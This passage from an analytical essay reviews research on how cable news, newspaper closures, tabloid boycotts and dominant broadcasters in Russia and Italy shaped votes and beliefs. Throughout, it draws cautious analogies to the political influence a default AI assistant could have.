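These results would be misleading if cable companies had given Fox good channel numbers in places that were already turning Republican. To check, Martin and Yurukoglu used residents' characteristics to predict how much Fox each area would watch and how it would vote. Fox's channel number was, if anything, slightly worse in areas predicted to watch more Fox and vote more Republican. It also had no clear relation to local votes or political donations in 1996, before Fox could have influenced either.

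The most convincing check uses satellite subscribers, who live in the same zip codes as cable subscribers and resemble them but see one national line-up. If low channel numbers on cable only reflected Fox's existing popularity in an area, satellite subscribers there would watch more Fox too. Each one-position increase in Fox's cable channel number reduced viewing by 0.26 minutes a week among cable subscribers. Among satellite subscribers the figure was 0.05 minutes, which could well be zero.

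So the channel numbers do seem to have been unrelated to local politics, but these checks can't fully establish whether the numbers affected votes only through Fox viewing. People who stop at Fox may watch less CNN, and some of the effect could come from what they no longer see. Martin and Yurukoglu's main estimates account for MSNBC's channel number but not CNN's. Viewers may also repeat what they hear to neighbours who never watch. Either possibility would distort the estimated effect per minute of Fox viewing, but not the estimated effect of the channel number itself on votes (the intent-to-treat effect).

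### How a third of a point becomes six points

Martin and Yurukoglu also wanted to estimate Fox's total effect on the vote. They couldn't do this directly from channel numbers, which changed viewing by only a few minutes, so they built a model of what people watch and how it changes their politics.

Each person in the model has a position on a scale from left to right, and so does each channel. To place the channels, Martin and Yurukoglu compared phrases in their transcripts with the phrases members of Congress use (Republicans in 2000 tended to speak of the "death tax", for example). People prefer channels close to their own position and watch more of those with low numbers. What they watch then pulls them towards it:

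$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{r_{\text{old}} + \rho \sum_c T_c\, s_c}{1 + \rho \sum_c T_c} + \text{random change}$$

Here $r$ is the person's position, $s_c$ is the position of channel $c$, and $T_c$ is the number of hours a week the person watches it. The strength of the pull, $\rho$, is estimated at 0.052, so someone who watches one channel for an hour a week moves about 5% of the way towards its position in a year. If nothing else changes, that person moves almost a fifth of the way in four years and a third of the way in eight. At each election, everyone to the right of a certain point votes Republican.

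Martin and Yurukoglu chose the model's parameters so that its simulated viewers matched the patterns in the real data, including the effect of channel numbers. They then reran the model without Fox on any cable system. They also calculated how far an owner could swing the vote by changing a channel's slant from the one that helps Republicans most to the one that helps Democrats most.

| Election | Republican share lost without Fox on cable | Largest swing Fox could cause | Largest swing for one owner of all three channels |
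|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 points | 1.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 2004 | 3.59 points | 9.6 points | 21.2 points |
| 2008 | 6.34 points | 15.7 points | 28.9 points |

The totals in the first column grow because Fox's audience roughly doubled between 2000 and 2008, the channel moved to the right, and influence accumulates in the model from year to year. The figure for 2000 is close to the 0.26 to 0.36 points from the corrected study of Fox's arrival. No such check exists for 2004 or 2008, when almost everyone with cable had Fox.

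People watched Fox for about an hour a week on average, and the direct estimate implies an effect of 7.2 points per hour. The 2008 total of 6.34 points is therefore roughly what one would get by assuming that every minute of Fox viewing was as persuasive as the few minutes the channel number added. That assumption may overstate Fox's influence, because much of an established channel's viewing comes from fans who already agree with it. The direct estimate is also imprecise, and its confidence interval, scaled to a full hour, runs from 0.3 to 15 points.

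The model assumes that viewers always move towards what they watch, so nobody watches Fox, dislikes it and moves left. To fit the data, it also has to place the channels about 17 times further apart than their language suggests. It implies that three more minutes of Fox a week in 2008 would raise a centrist's chance of voting Republican by a full point, over twice the average effect in the direct estimate. Martin and Yurukoglu measured the 0.3 points, though with a wide margin of error. The 6.34 points depends on the model being right, and I would not expect it to be accurate to within a few points.

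The same caution applies to the model's persuasion rates for Fox, which were 58% in 2000, 27% in 2004 and 28% in 2008. These rates include every Fox viewer who began as a Democrat and ended up supporting the Republicans, including any who would have switched without Fox. They are not comparable with DellaVigna and Kaplan's 3% to 28%.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to assistants because it describes one company controlling several sources at once. Martin and Yurukoglu call it a worst case because it assumes an owner who cares only about votes. A channel normally loses viewers by being slanted. They estimate that Fox could have gained about 35 minutes of average weekly viewing in 2008 by moving towards the centre. The risk of losing viewers limits slant only if people leave a channel they find too slanted, and users of a default assistant may be slow to leave.

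### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Votes are weak evidence of what people know or believe. The most direct evidence of how cable news affects either is an experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, published in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They recruited roughly 800 people who regularly watched Fox and rarely watched CNN. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), these viewers reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% of them called themselves Republicans.

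Broockman and Kalla assigned more than 300 regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN during September 2020, shortly before the presidential election. News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022) reports that they paid the viewers $15 an hour for up to seven hours a week and used news quizzes to check that they were paying attention. After a month, the viewers had less polarised attitudes about current events and policies, and more moderate views of politicians and parties. For instance, they were less likely to expect that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Democrats won. Matthew Yglesias, a commentator quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, called the changes "reasonably large" for a one-month experiment.

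Mediaite's *What Happens To Fox News Viewers When They Are Paid to Watch* lists three mechanisms that Broockman and Kalla consider. A channel can influence people through the topics it covers (agenda setting), the way it presents them (framing), and what the researchers call partisan coverage filtering. Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* explains filtering as reporting or omitting information depending on whether it helps the channel's side. Fox viewers who watched CNN learned things that Fox had not reported. An assistant could do the same by omitting inconvenient facts from an otherwise accurate answer, but it has less control over the agenda because users usually decide what to ask.

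Broockman and Kalla never told the CNN group to stop watching Fox, so participants could record it and watch it later, as Truth or Fiction points out. The results therefore show what happened when people added a second source, perhaps while watching less of the first. They suggest that a second source can change beliefs even when the first remains available, which makes them relevant to people who use two assistants.

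Guess and colleagues' homepage experiment, by contrast, found no measurable change in opinions. A likely reason is that the new homepage added only a few page views a day, while Broockman and Kalla paid people to watch up to an hour of television a day. Exposure from a default assistant could fall anywhere between these two, depending on how often people ask it about the news.

The Fox viewers also had to be paid to watch CNN. According to Poynter (2022), Broockman argues that partisan channels are powerful partly because their viewers don't want to watch anything else. A lower channel number for CNN would probably not have made such viewers switch. They could be easier to reach through an assistant, because someone who would never choose CNN may still ask whatever assistant is on their phone about an election, without thinking of it as a news source.

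## What changes when newspapers close or a town has only one?

Fox News added a slanted channel to towns that already had plenty of other news, whereas a newspaper closure takes a source away. If Nadia's town loses its only paper, she may never hear that her representative in Congress voted against money for the local hospital. She knows less, but nothing has pushed her to the left or the right. Tom's town keeps its paper, which reports the vote but always takes the representative's side, so the news he gets is slanted. A default assistant could have either effect, by replacing a source that told people more or by giving answers with a consistent lean.

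### The first paper in town

The largest study of newspapers opening and closing is Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson's *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011). They used directories of American daily papers from 1869 to 2004 and focused on the years up to 1928, before radio and television were common. The directories record more than a thousand cases in which a county's only daily opened or closed. For each opening or closure, they compared the change in the county's turnout since the last presidential election with the change in other counties in the same state.

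An extra newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points on average. Most of this effect came from the first paper in a county, which raised turnout by 1.0 point. That is about eight times as much as an average rainy election day lowers it. Second and third papers had much smaller effects, probably because many of their readers already had a paper. The first paper led about 25% of eligible voters to read a daily, so reading one raised a person's chance of voting by roughly 4 points (1.0 / 0.25). The persuasion rate is about 13%, a little below the 15.6% for the New Haven canvassers.

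Publishers chose where to open newspapers, which could have distorted these results. They preferred growing towns, but newcomers vote less than established residents, so growth should have made the newspapers' effect on turnout look smaller. Turnout was drifting down before newspapers arrived and rose when they did. Gentzkow and colleagues also found that trade, legal and financial papers, which opened in similarly growing places but carried little politics, didn't raise turnout.

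Once most homes had television, the effect on presidential turnout disappeared. The effect on congressional turnout may have persisted, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Television covered presidential campaigns well but local representatives badly, so people could still learn more about their representatives from a newspaper. The political scientist Jeffrey Mondak's comparison of Pittsburgh during a 1992 newspaper strike with Cleveland fits this explanation. He found that people in Pittsburgh knew less about the congressional candidates but no less about the presidential ones.

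In Italy, *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) found that new newspapers raised turnout in municipal elections and helped sitting mayors win re-election. These effects were not limited to a town's first newspaper.

### Why partisan papers didn't change party votes

Many of the early American papers openly supported a party. Gentzkow and colleagues classified 2,566 as Republican and 2,431 as Democratic. The Republican ticket received 48% of presidential-ticket mentions in Republican papers and 30% in Democratic papers. Yet when a partisan paper opened or closed, the parties' vote shares barely changed. The estimates rule out an effect of more than about 0.4 percentage points from replacing a county's only Democratic paper with a Republican one. That upper bound corresponds to a persuasion rate of 3.4%.

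Gentzkow and colleagues contrast this with the 11.6% that DellaVigna and Kaplan found for Fox News using the narrow diary audience. With the broader recall audience, that figure falls to 3.4%, which is right at the limit of the range consistent with the newspaper estimates, so the two studies may not disagree.

Publishers' incentives help explain the lack of an effect. The owner of a town's only paper wants to sell it to as many residents as possible, so has a financial reason to share their politics. Gentzkow and colleagues could predict a new paper's affiliation 67% of the time just from which party had won the county at the previous election. A Republican paper in a Republican town has few people left to persuade. A second paper has more reason to support the other party, so it has more people to persuade. The estimated effects of second papers tended to be larger, but they were too imprecise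 to distinguish from zero. The papers were also open about which party they supported, so readers could discount what they read.

So the result applies to monopoly papers that suited their towns. It isn't evidence of what would happen if a town disagreed with its only paper. A default assistant could be closer to that situation, since a company ships the same product to Republican and Democratic towns and doesn't usually declare a party. An assistant that adapts to each user's politics, as Grok did in the audit with scripted users, is more like the old monopoly papers. It may persuade few people because it mostly agrees with them.

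### When papers close or cut back

*The Cincinnati Post* printed its last edition on New Year's Eve 2007, leaving the city with one daily, the *Enquirer*. *Do Newspapers Matter?* (Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido, 2013) compared suburbs that the *Post* had covered heavily with suburbs it had covered less, before and after the closure. In the Kentucky suburbs that relied on the *Post* most, fewer people ran for municipal office the next year, incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout and campaign spending fell. These changes occurred even though the *Enquirer* increased its coverage there, at least for a while. Turnout was still lower in 2010, but the other effects had faded.

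The *Post*'s closing date had been known for 30 years, so a sudden local slump in 2007 can't explain why it closed when it did. But the study covers only one closure and a limited number of suburbs, and Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido call their findings statistically imprecise. Still, the *Post* sold only 27,000 copies by the end, so a source can matter without a large audience if it is the one that covers the town council.

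*Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (Darr, Hitt and Dunaway, 2018) compared split-ticket voting, which means supporting one party for president and another for the Senate, in two groups of counties across the country. The first group was 66 counties that lost a daily or weekly paper between 2009 and 2012. The second was 77 counties in the same states that were similar in population, income, education, race, broadband access and how lopsided their 2008 vote had been. The study measured split-ticket voting as the gap between Barack Obama's share of a county's vote in 2012 and the Democratic Senate candidate's share.

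The gap was 1.9 percentage points smaller where a paper had closed, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 3.7 points. The main doubt is whether voters in these counties already split their tickets less before the paper closed. Darr and colleagues couldn't match counties on earlier ticket-splitting, because most of those that lost a paper had held no Senate election in 2008. They did check 25 counties whose papers closed in 2013 or 2014 and found no sign of a smaller gap in the 2012 election, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

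Darr and colleagues also tried to find out why people split their tickets less. If voters knew too little about the Senate candidates, more of them should have left the Senate race blank, but they didn't. Darr and colleagues think people turned to national news and relied more on party labels. But as they acknowledge, a voter who knows nothing about the candidates can also follow the party label, so the test can't clearly separate the two explanations.

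### A website with no news on it

Newspapers can also lose their reporters without closing. Classified ads brought in 40% of American newspapers' advertising revenue in 2000. Craigslist, a website where most people can post such ads for free, then spread from San Francisco across the country, reaching 331 locations by 2008. Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, compared counties before and after Craigslist arrived with counties it had not reached.

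In a 2021 draft of the study, Djourelova and colleagues estimate that local papers cut about 6% of their jobs after Craigslist arrived. Papers that had employed a manager for classified advertisements, and so probably depended on them more, cut 14%. Editors who covered politics were especially likely to lose their jobs. The number of papers didn't change, but their mentions of local members of Congress fell by around 30%. Mentions of national party leaders and coverage of sport and crime didn't fall. Readership fell, mainly among people interested in news, and they don't seem to have made up for it with online news, national papers, radio or television.

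Turnout didn't change, but split-ticket voting fell and ideologically extreme candidates did better. Martin's explanation in Stanford GSB's *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* is that primary voters found it harder to tell moderates from extremists when fewer reporters covered the candidates.

Craigslist went first to large towns with good internet connections, which could bias the comparison. After Djourelova and colleagues adjust for population and the number of internet providers, its arrival date has no clear relation to the size or circulation of local papers. But the number of providers is only a rough measure of internet use, so if going online itself made people vote along party lines, the estimates could still include some of that effect. Internet use is a less plausible explanation for why papers with a classifieds manager cut so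 many more jobs than other papers.

*Media Competition and News Diets* reports a similar pattern in an older case, the spread of television between 1944 and 1964. As newspapers lost readers and advertising to television, they printed less, especially less local news. Split-ticket voting also declined.

Craigslist changed what people knew about their representatives, even if they had never visited the site, because it changed the newspapers they read. A default assistant could also affect people who don't use it if it kept readers or advertising away from news sites. The hypothetical phone experiment would not measure this effect, because both groups would be reading the same weakened newspapers.

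### A free subscription

Unlike the studies of closures, *Does the Media Matter?* (Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, 2009) randomised who got a newspaper. The researchers found 3,347 households in a Virginia county outside Washington that took neither the liberal-leaning *Washington Post* nor the conservative *Washington Times*. About a month before the 2005 election for governor, they gave some households a free ten-week subscription to the *Post*, some one to the *Times*, and the rest nothing. A week after the election, they interviewed 1,081 people.

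Among those who said they had voted, support for the Democratic candidate was 11 points higher in the *Post* group than in the group with no subscription, and 7 points higher in the *Times* group, although the *Times* had endorsed the Republican. Neither paper improved people's answers to factual questions about the news. On an index of views about the parties, President Bush and their own ideology, people who got either paper were 0.07 SD more liberal, a difference that could be due to chance.

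Gerber and colleagues suggest that the two papers' similarities mattered more than their differences. It was a bad autumn for Republicans, and both papers reported the casualties in Iraq, the investigation into who had leaked a CIA officer's name, and Bush's failed nomination of Harriet Miers to the Supreme Court. The Democratic candidate was also fairly conservative, so the *Times* had less reason to attack him.

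Their third explanation is that the sample was too small. The difference between the *Post* and *Times* groups was about 4 points in the direction expected from the papers' slants, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6 to 14. The experiment would probably have missed a slant effect several times larger than the effect of Fox News on the 2000 election. The results are therefore too imprecise to support the conclusion in J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Effect of Media on Voting Behavior and Political Opinions*, that exposure to news had a stronger effect than its slant.

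### The boycott of *The Sun*

On April 15, 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. *The Sun*, then Britain's most popular tabloid, falsely blamed the supporters and claimed that some had stolen from the dead. People across Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, stopped buying the paper, and many shops there still refuse to sell it.

*The Sun* also campaigned against the European Union for decades. Foos and Bischof (2022), in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, found that 92% of a sample of its editorials on European integration from 1996 to 2016 were negative, compared with 10% in its main rival, the *Daily Mirror*. Because the boycott had nothing to do with Europe, they could use it as a natural experiment, comparing Merseyside with the rest of northern England in a yearly national survey that ran from before the disaster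 until 2004.

The share of people in Merseyside who said they read *The Sun* fell from 18% to 7%, while the share in the rest of the north didn't change. Support for leaving the EU fell 11 points more in Merseyside than elsewhere in the north (95% confidence interval about 5 to 18 points). Estimates from other versions of the analysis ranged from 7 to 17 points. In the 2016 referendum, Merseyside's leave vote was 8 to 9 points lower than expected from its 1975 referendum vote and the trend in other northern areas.

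Many former readers switched to the *Mirror*, which was friendlier to the EU but hardly discussed it. In the sample of editorials from 1996 to 2000, the *Mirror* had one about European integration and *The Sun* had 62. So the boycott mostly replaced hostile coverage with very little coverage, and Foos and Bischof attribute the change in opinion to the loss of hostile coverage.

Several details support the view that the boycott of *The Sun* made people in Merseyside more favourable to the EU. Opinion changed most among unskilled and semi-skilled workers, who had been the most likely to read the paper. The effect also appeared among people who were 16 or younger when the boycott began. Extra EU funding for Merseyside might also have improved opinion of the EU, but it began in 1994, after most of the change.

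The size of the effect is harder to believe. Readership and support for leaving both fell by 11 points. If the boycott changed only the minds of people who gave up the paper, nearly all of them would have had to switch sides. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, almost half would have. The boycott may also have affected people who used to leaf through a colleague's copy or who argued about Europe with someone who read it. The free *Post* subscriptions raised the same problem, with an impossible persuasion rate of 110%, and there too people may have read more than they reported.

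The boycott may also have changed opinions without reducing how much anyone read about Europe. Hating *The Sun* became part of being from Liverpool, and people who despise a newspaper may turn against the causes it supports. Since Merseyside is a single region, the estimated effect of the boycott would also include the effect of anything else that set the region apart after 1989. The direction of the result is convincing, but 11 points probably overstates how much reading *The Sun* changed its readers' views.

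### Why did slant matter on Merseyside and not in Virginia?

| | Free *Post* or *Times* | Boycott of *The Sun* |
|---|---|---|
| Time before researchers measured opinions | About a month | Up to 15 years |
| Change in regular newspaper reading | Up 7 points (any paper) | Down 11 points (*The Sun*) |
| Main issues | Bush, Iraq, the governor's race | Leaving the EU |
| What the comparison group read | Mostly what they had read before | *The Sun* as usual |

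The most obvious difference is time. A month of the *Times* can't do much to change political opinions formed over a lifetime, whereas someone who grew up in Merseyside after 1989 could miss thousands of editions of *The Sun*. Most of the effect on Merseyside had appeared by 1994, though, so the relevant period is about five years.

Foos and Bischof give equal weight to the issue itself. Most Americans had firm opinions about the Iraq War by 2005, but in 1989 many people in Britain had not thought much about European integration, and *The Sun* was one of the main places they came across it. Readers often bought the paper for the football and the celebrities, so they were not looking for political arguments and had little reason to be on guard. People who ask an assistant for recipes and occasionally about the news are in a similar position.

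The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. The Virginia experiment was also too small to rule out an effect of slant. The studies are better read as showing that slant had a visible effect in one place, under conditions that favoured it, than as contradicting each other.

### Lost information and slant have different effects, up to a point

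These studies suggest a simple rule. Losing a source changes whether people take part in politics and how much they know about local affairs, while changing their opinions takes years of a consistent line. The rule fits some of the evidence better than the rest:

| Study | What happened | Participation and knowledge | Votes and opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentzkow and colleagues | Papers opened and closed | Turnout rose with the first paper | No detectable effect of partisan papers |
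| Drago and colleagues | Papers opened and closed | Turnout rose with new papers | Mayors won again more often |
| Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido | One paper closed | Turnout and candidacies fell | Incumbents won more often |
| Darr and colleagues | Papers closed | No more blank Senate votes | Less split-ticket voting |
| Djourelova and colleagues | Papers cut staff | Less local political news, same turnout | Less split-ticket voting, more support for extreme candidates |
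| Gerber and colleagues | Households got a paper | No gain in knowledge | More Democratic votes with either paper |
| Foos and Bischof | Readers dropped a slanted paper | Not part of the study | Less support for leaving the EU |

The effect on turnout is less consistent. Turnout fell in the Cincinnati suburbs but not where Craigslist weakened the papers. Perhaps a thinner paper is still enough to remind people that there is an election, even if it no longer covers the candidates in much detail.

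Losing information can also change how people vote without changing what they want. Someone who used to support a Republican senator and a Democratic president may start voting Democratic for both because she no longer hears anything about the senator, even if her views on taxes or abortion haven't changed. A researcher who saw only her votes might wrongly conclude that some source had persuaded her. Similarly, if people with a certain default assistant began voting more along party lines, its answers might be slanted, or they might just be poor on local politics.

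Almost all the evidence for the claim about opinions comes from *The Sun*. The old partisan papers also took a consistent line for years, but the parties they backed didn't gain vote share in later elections, so long exposure alone is not enough. It seems to matter whether the source tells people something they don't already believe, on a subject where they haven't yet taken sides. In the Virginia experiment, votes changed within weeks, but apparently in response to the news that both papers carried rather than to either paper's slant.

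A default assistant's effects could therefore appear first in what people know about their town and whether they vote, which a survey of political opinions would miss. A lasting change of opinion is more likely on subjects new to the user, and only if the assistant leans the same way for years. Newspaper readers, however, could nearly always buy another paper or turn on the radio, which not everyone living under a television monopoly could do.

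## What did dominant broadcasters do to their audiences' beliefs?

In 1999 about three quarters of Russians could watch NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government, and the rest could not. Comparing the two groups shows the effect a single dissenting source can have when all the others favor the same side. In Italy, a milder case, Silvio Berlusconi owned three of the seven national channels and also had influence over the state broadcaster whenever he was prime minister. Italians could read any newspaper they liked, but most got their political news from television.

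### One independent channel in Russia

Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, studied the Russian parliamentary election of December 1999. The state channels promoted Unity, a party the government's allies had created a few months earlier. NTV, which was independent of the government, criticised Unity and covered several opposition parties more favourably. It was not neutral, because its owner, the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, had fallen out with the people in power.

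Whether a town could receive NTV depended largely on the strength of the nearest transmitter and its distance from the town. Many of the transmitters dated from a Soviet educational channel, so nobody had placed them with this election in mind. Enikolopov and colleagues compared places that had the signal with places that did not, adjusting for differences such as population and income. The two groups had voted similarly in 1995.

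Access to NTV lowered Unity's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, which suggests that some people who would have voted for Unity stayed home instead of switching parties. In a survey of individual voters, people who watched NTV were also more likely to vote for the opposition than people who didn't, even when both had stated the same voting intentions a month before.

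A rough calculation shows how persuasive the channel must have been. Unity won about 23% of the national vote. If NTV cost it 8.9 points among the three-quarters of the population who could receive the channel, Unity would have won about 30% without it:

$$23.3 + 0.75 \times 8.9 \approx 30$$

Where NTV was available, Unity lost about 8.9 of every 30 votes it would otherwise have had, or 30%, because of the channel. Not everyone with a signal watched. If half did, and only they were affected, Unity lost about 60% of the votes it would have had from them. The same reasoning for the opposition parties gives a much lower persuasion rate, between 6% and 9% if everyone with a signal watched, and double that if half did.

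However, NTV was not necessarily much better at turning people against Unity than at winning votes for the opposition. The two effects on the vote were similar, at 8.9 and 6.3 percentage points. The rates differ mainly because the first divides by the minority who would have voted for Unity, while the second divides by the majority who would not have voted for the opposition.

Either way, the effect on votes was about thirty times that of Fox News in 2000. Several differences between the countries could explain this, though two elections can't show which mattered most. NTV was one of three big national channels, while Fox was a new cable channel with a small audience. Unity was so new that few voters can have felt loyal to it, whereas most Americans had known the Republicans all their lives. And Russians without NTV heard only one side on every national channel, so more of what NTV broadcast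 was new to its viewers.

The third difference is the most relevant to assistants. A default assistant could have a large effect on a person's beliefs, in either direction, if it disagrees with everything else they read, but a smaller one if it repeats what their other sources already say.

### When Italy got 78 more channels

In Italy, new channels weakened a dominant broadcaster without giving viewers much rival news. *Telecracy* (Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso, 2015) studied the switch from analogue to digital television, which EU rules required and which brought 78 new free channels. Before the switch, Berlusconi's company Mediaset and the state broadcaster Rai together had more than 86% of the audience, and over 85% of Italians relied on television as their only or main source of political information.

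The government divided the country into areas and gave each a date for switching off the analogue signal, based partly on the type of transmission equipment installed in the 1950s. In Piedmont, the western provinces of Turin and Cuneo switched about six months before the regional election of March 2010, and the eastern provinces about six months after it.

The candidate of Berlusconi's coalition won by less than half a point. Compared with the 2005 election, the coalition's vote fell by about 4.5 points more in the west than in the east, with estimates ranging from 3.3 to 7.1 points across versions of the analysis. About 40% of eastern households had already switched to digital by choice, so access to the new channels was only 60 points higher in the west. Dividing estimates of 3.3 and 4.5 points by 0.6 gives Barone and colleagues' range of 5.5 to 7.5 points for the full effect of digital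 television.

The comparison covers 1,206 towns, but they belong to only eight provinces, two of which switched early. Anything else that set Turin and Cuneo apart in 2010 could be mistaken for an effect of television. For example, the coalition's candidate, Roberto Cota, came from Novara in the east and may have had a home advantage there. But that advantage would probably fade gradually with distance, and the gap was no smaller among towns close to the border between the two areas. The west also showed no unusual fall in support for Berlusconi's party in the European election of June 2009, a few months before it switched. Barone and colleagues also compared Cuneo with the neighbouring region of Liguria, which switched later, and again found a larger fall where digital television had arrived. The difference was 2.5 to 4.7 points.

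Most viewers who changed channel switched from slanted news to films and children's programmes, rather than to news with a different view. Between October 2008 and December 2010, the share of the national early-evening audience watching entertainment-only channels rose from 1% to 11%, while the share watching digital news channels rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. People did not turn to newspapers or the internet instead. Similarly, many readers on Merseyside replaced *The Sun*, which attacked Europe, with a paper that hardly mentioned it.

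Barone and colleagues conclude that at least a fifth of digital viewers changed how they voted, but this overstates their result. They divide an effect of 5.6 points by 0.6 to get 9.3, then divide that by 0.46, the share of eastern voters who didn't support Berlusconi's candidate. They should have divided by the 54% who did support him, because he could only lose votes from his supporters. That gives 17% of his potential voters. As a share of everyone who gained digital television, the net change is 9.3%, or about one person in eleven.

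### Why didn't viewers allow for the slant?

Italians knew who owned Mediaset, and after fifteen years they could have learned to discount its news. Barone and colleagues use a simple model to explain why that might not be enough. In each period the news reports how good Berlusconi's candidate is compared with the rival, and the report is too favourable by a fixed amount:

$$m = q + s$$

Here $m$ is the report, $q$ is the true difference between the candidates, and $s$ is the slant. A viewer can't see $q$ or $s$ separately. But the true differences average out over many elections and the slant doesn't, so a careful viewer eventually works out $s$ and subtracts it. Other viewers subtract only part of it. Once they have had time to learn, and leaving aside their prior opinions, they believe roughly

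$$m - (1 - \lambda)s = q + \lambda s$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the slant that gets through. For someone with $\lambda = 0$, the slant has stopped working and removing it changes nothing. If $\lambda = 0.5$, half of it still counts as information about the candidate. Since Berlusconi's coalition lost votes when people saw less slanted news, Barone and colleagues infer that $\lambda$ was above zero for many viewers. They argue that telling people about a conflict of interest is therefore not sufficient protection.

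The study didn't measure what people believed about the candidates, so the model is one possible explanation of the votes. Lower turnout may explain some of the effect. In the switched towns with the most elderly residents, turnout was about 3 points lower than in other switched towns, and the coalition's candidate lost a further 2.3 points. People who no longer saw flattering news about their side may have had less reason to vote.

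If the model is right, labels on assistants may not help users much. A user who knows that a company has an interest in some answer still has to guess how much that interest has distorted the answer. Italian television had a steady slant that viewers could learn, while an assistant's slant can vary with the user and the software version.

### Less crime news, less worry about crime

*News Media and Crime Perceptions* (Mastrorocco and Minale, 2018) used the same switch to digital television, across almost all of Italy, to study people's worries instead of their votes. The six main channels carried about twice as many crime stories as La7, the one independent national channel, and Mediaset's channels carried the most. Around 80% of Italians thought crime was rising, although recorded crime was flat or falling.

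Italy's official statistics agency asks a large sample of Italians every year to name up to three priority problems for the country. From 2007 to 2010, 57% named crime. Mastrorocco and Minale compared how this share changed in regions that had switched to digital television and in regions that had not. The switch cut the six main channels' share of the early-evening audience by about 8 percentage points.

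Across all ages, the fall in concern about crime was too small to distinguish from zero. Among people aged 50 to 65, however, the share naming crime fell by 4.6 points, and among those over 65 it fell by 5.2. People under 50 showed almost no change at first. Finding an effect only in some groups can be a sign of chance, but here the pattern makes sense, because older Italians watched more television and used other media less. Several further results support the idea that television was responsible:

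- The effect grew by about 1.5 points for every extra half-hour a day that people of a given type usually watched.
- It was stronger among the kinds of people who didn't use the internet or listen to the radio, though not clearly stronger among those who didn't read newspapers.
- Older people who never watched television showed little or no change.
- Concern didn't fall in the year before a region switched, and it kept falling for more than a year afterwards.

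Mastrorocco and Minale found no clear drop in how often people followed politics or in how many problems they named, which suggests that a general loss of interest in public affairs doesn't explain why people named crime less often. Concern about unemployment and immigration didn't measurably change either, and the main channels had not covered those subjects much more than La7 did. After the switch, people's concern about crime followed local rates of violent and drug crime more closely, so their worries may have become a little more realistic.

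The survey didn't ask people to estimate the crime rate, so someone who stopped naming crime may still have believed it was rising but thought that hospitals were now a bigger problem. Also, only a handful of regions had switched by the spring of 2010, the last survey in the main analysis, so a change specific to one or two of them could strongly affect the result.

Even so, this is the clearest evidence from broadcasting that a source can shape beliefs through the subjects it chooses. The crime coverage could have had this effect even if every story was true. More Italians trusted the centre-right on crime, so Berlusconi's coalition could have lost votes as people worried less about it, although the study can't show how many.

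An assistant has this kind of influence mainly when it offers a morning news summary or suggests what to ask next. The results for people with few other sources suggest that, if assistants work like Italian television, someone who relies only on the default assistant will be easier to influence than someone who already reads widely.

### Political effects without politics

Early access to Berlusconi's Mediaset channels seems to have won him votes later, even though the channels carried no news at the time and he did not yet have a party. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, studied the spread of Mediaset across Italy in the early 1980s, when it showed light entertainment. Some towns could receive it several years before others, partly because transmitters arrived at different times and partly because hills blocked the signal.

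In 1994, when Berlusconi first ran for office, his party did better in the towns that had received Mediaset before 1985. The difference was 1 to 2 percentage points, according to an earlier draft (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2013), and the advantage lasted for five elections. The party didn't exist when the early programmes aired, so ordinary news slant in those years can't explain the advantage.

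The effect came from the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly. People who had grown up with Mediaset did worse on measures of cognitive skill as adults and were less civic-minded, which Durante and colleagues think made them more receptive to populist rhetoric. This can't fully explain the effect on people who were already old in the 1980s. They may have become attached to the channels through the entertainment, kept watching once news was added, and then been persuaded by its slant.

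Assistants could influence people through the second path even if nobody planned it. Someone who starts by asking an assistant for recipes and homework help might get used to asking it things, and some years later ask it how to vote in a referendum. The first path is more speculative for assistants, because watching game shows and using an assistant train different habits. If either path applies, checking only an assistant's political answers would miss some of its political effects.

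Removing political news can also be deliberate. *Panem et circenses* uses more than 20,000 hours of Italian television transcripts to study this as a way to gain electoral support during the 2011 financial crisis.

### How much can changing channel offset?

Some viewers stop watching a channel they dislike. Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, studied what happened when Berlusconi's coalition took power and news on Italian public television moved to the right. Some left-wing viewers switched from the main public channel to another public channel that the left still controlled. Right-leaning viewers began watching more public television, though it was still to the left of Berlusconi's private channels. Trust also rose among right-wing viewers of public television and fell among left-wing ones.

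Both moves pushed the average viewer's news back towards the left, but they offset the change in content only partially. An example with invented numbers shows why a full offset is difficult. Suppose 100 people each watch one channel, and a higher number means news further to the right:

| Channel | Position before | Position after | Viewers before | Viewers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main public channel | 0 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
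| Left-wing public channel | −5 | −5 | 20 | 25 |
| Private channels | 6 | 6 | 40 | 35 |

The main public channel loses five left-wing viewers to the left-wing channel and gains five right-wing viewers from the private ones. Before the change, the average person watched news at position 1.4. If nobody had switched, the average would have moved to 3.0. With switching it moves to 2.45, so viewers offset 0.55 of the 1.6-point shift, or about a third.

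The people who leave the channel that moved are responsible for most of this. The share of the shift they offset is

$$\phi \times \frac{g}{d}$$

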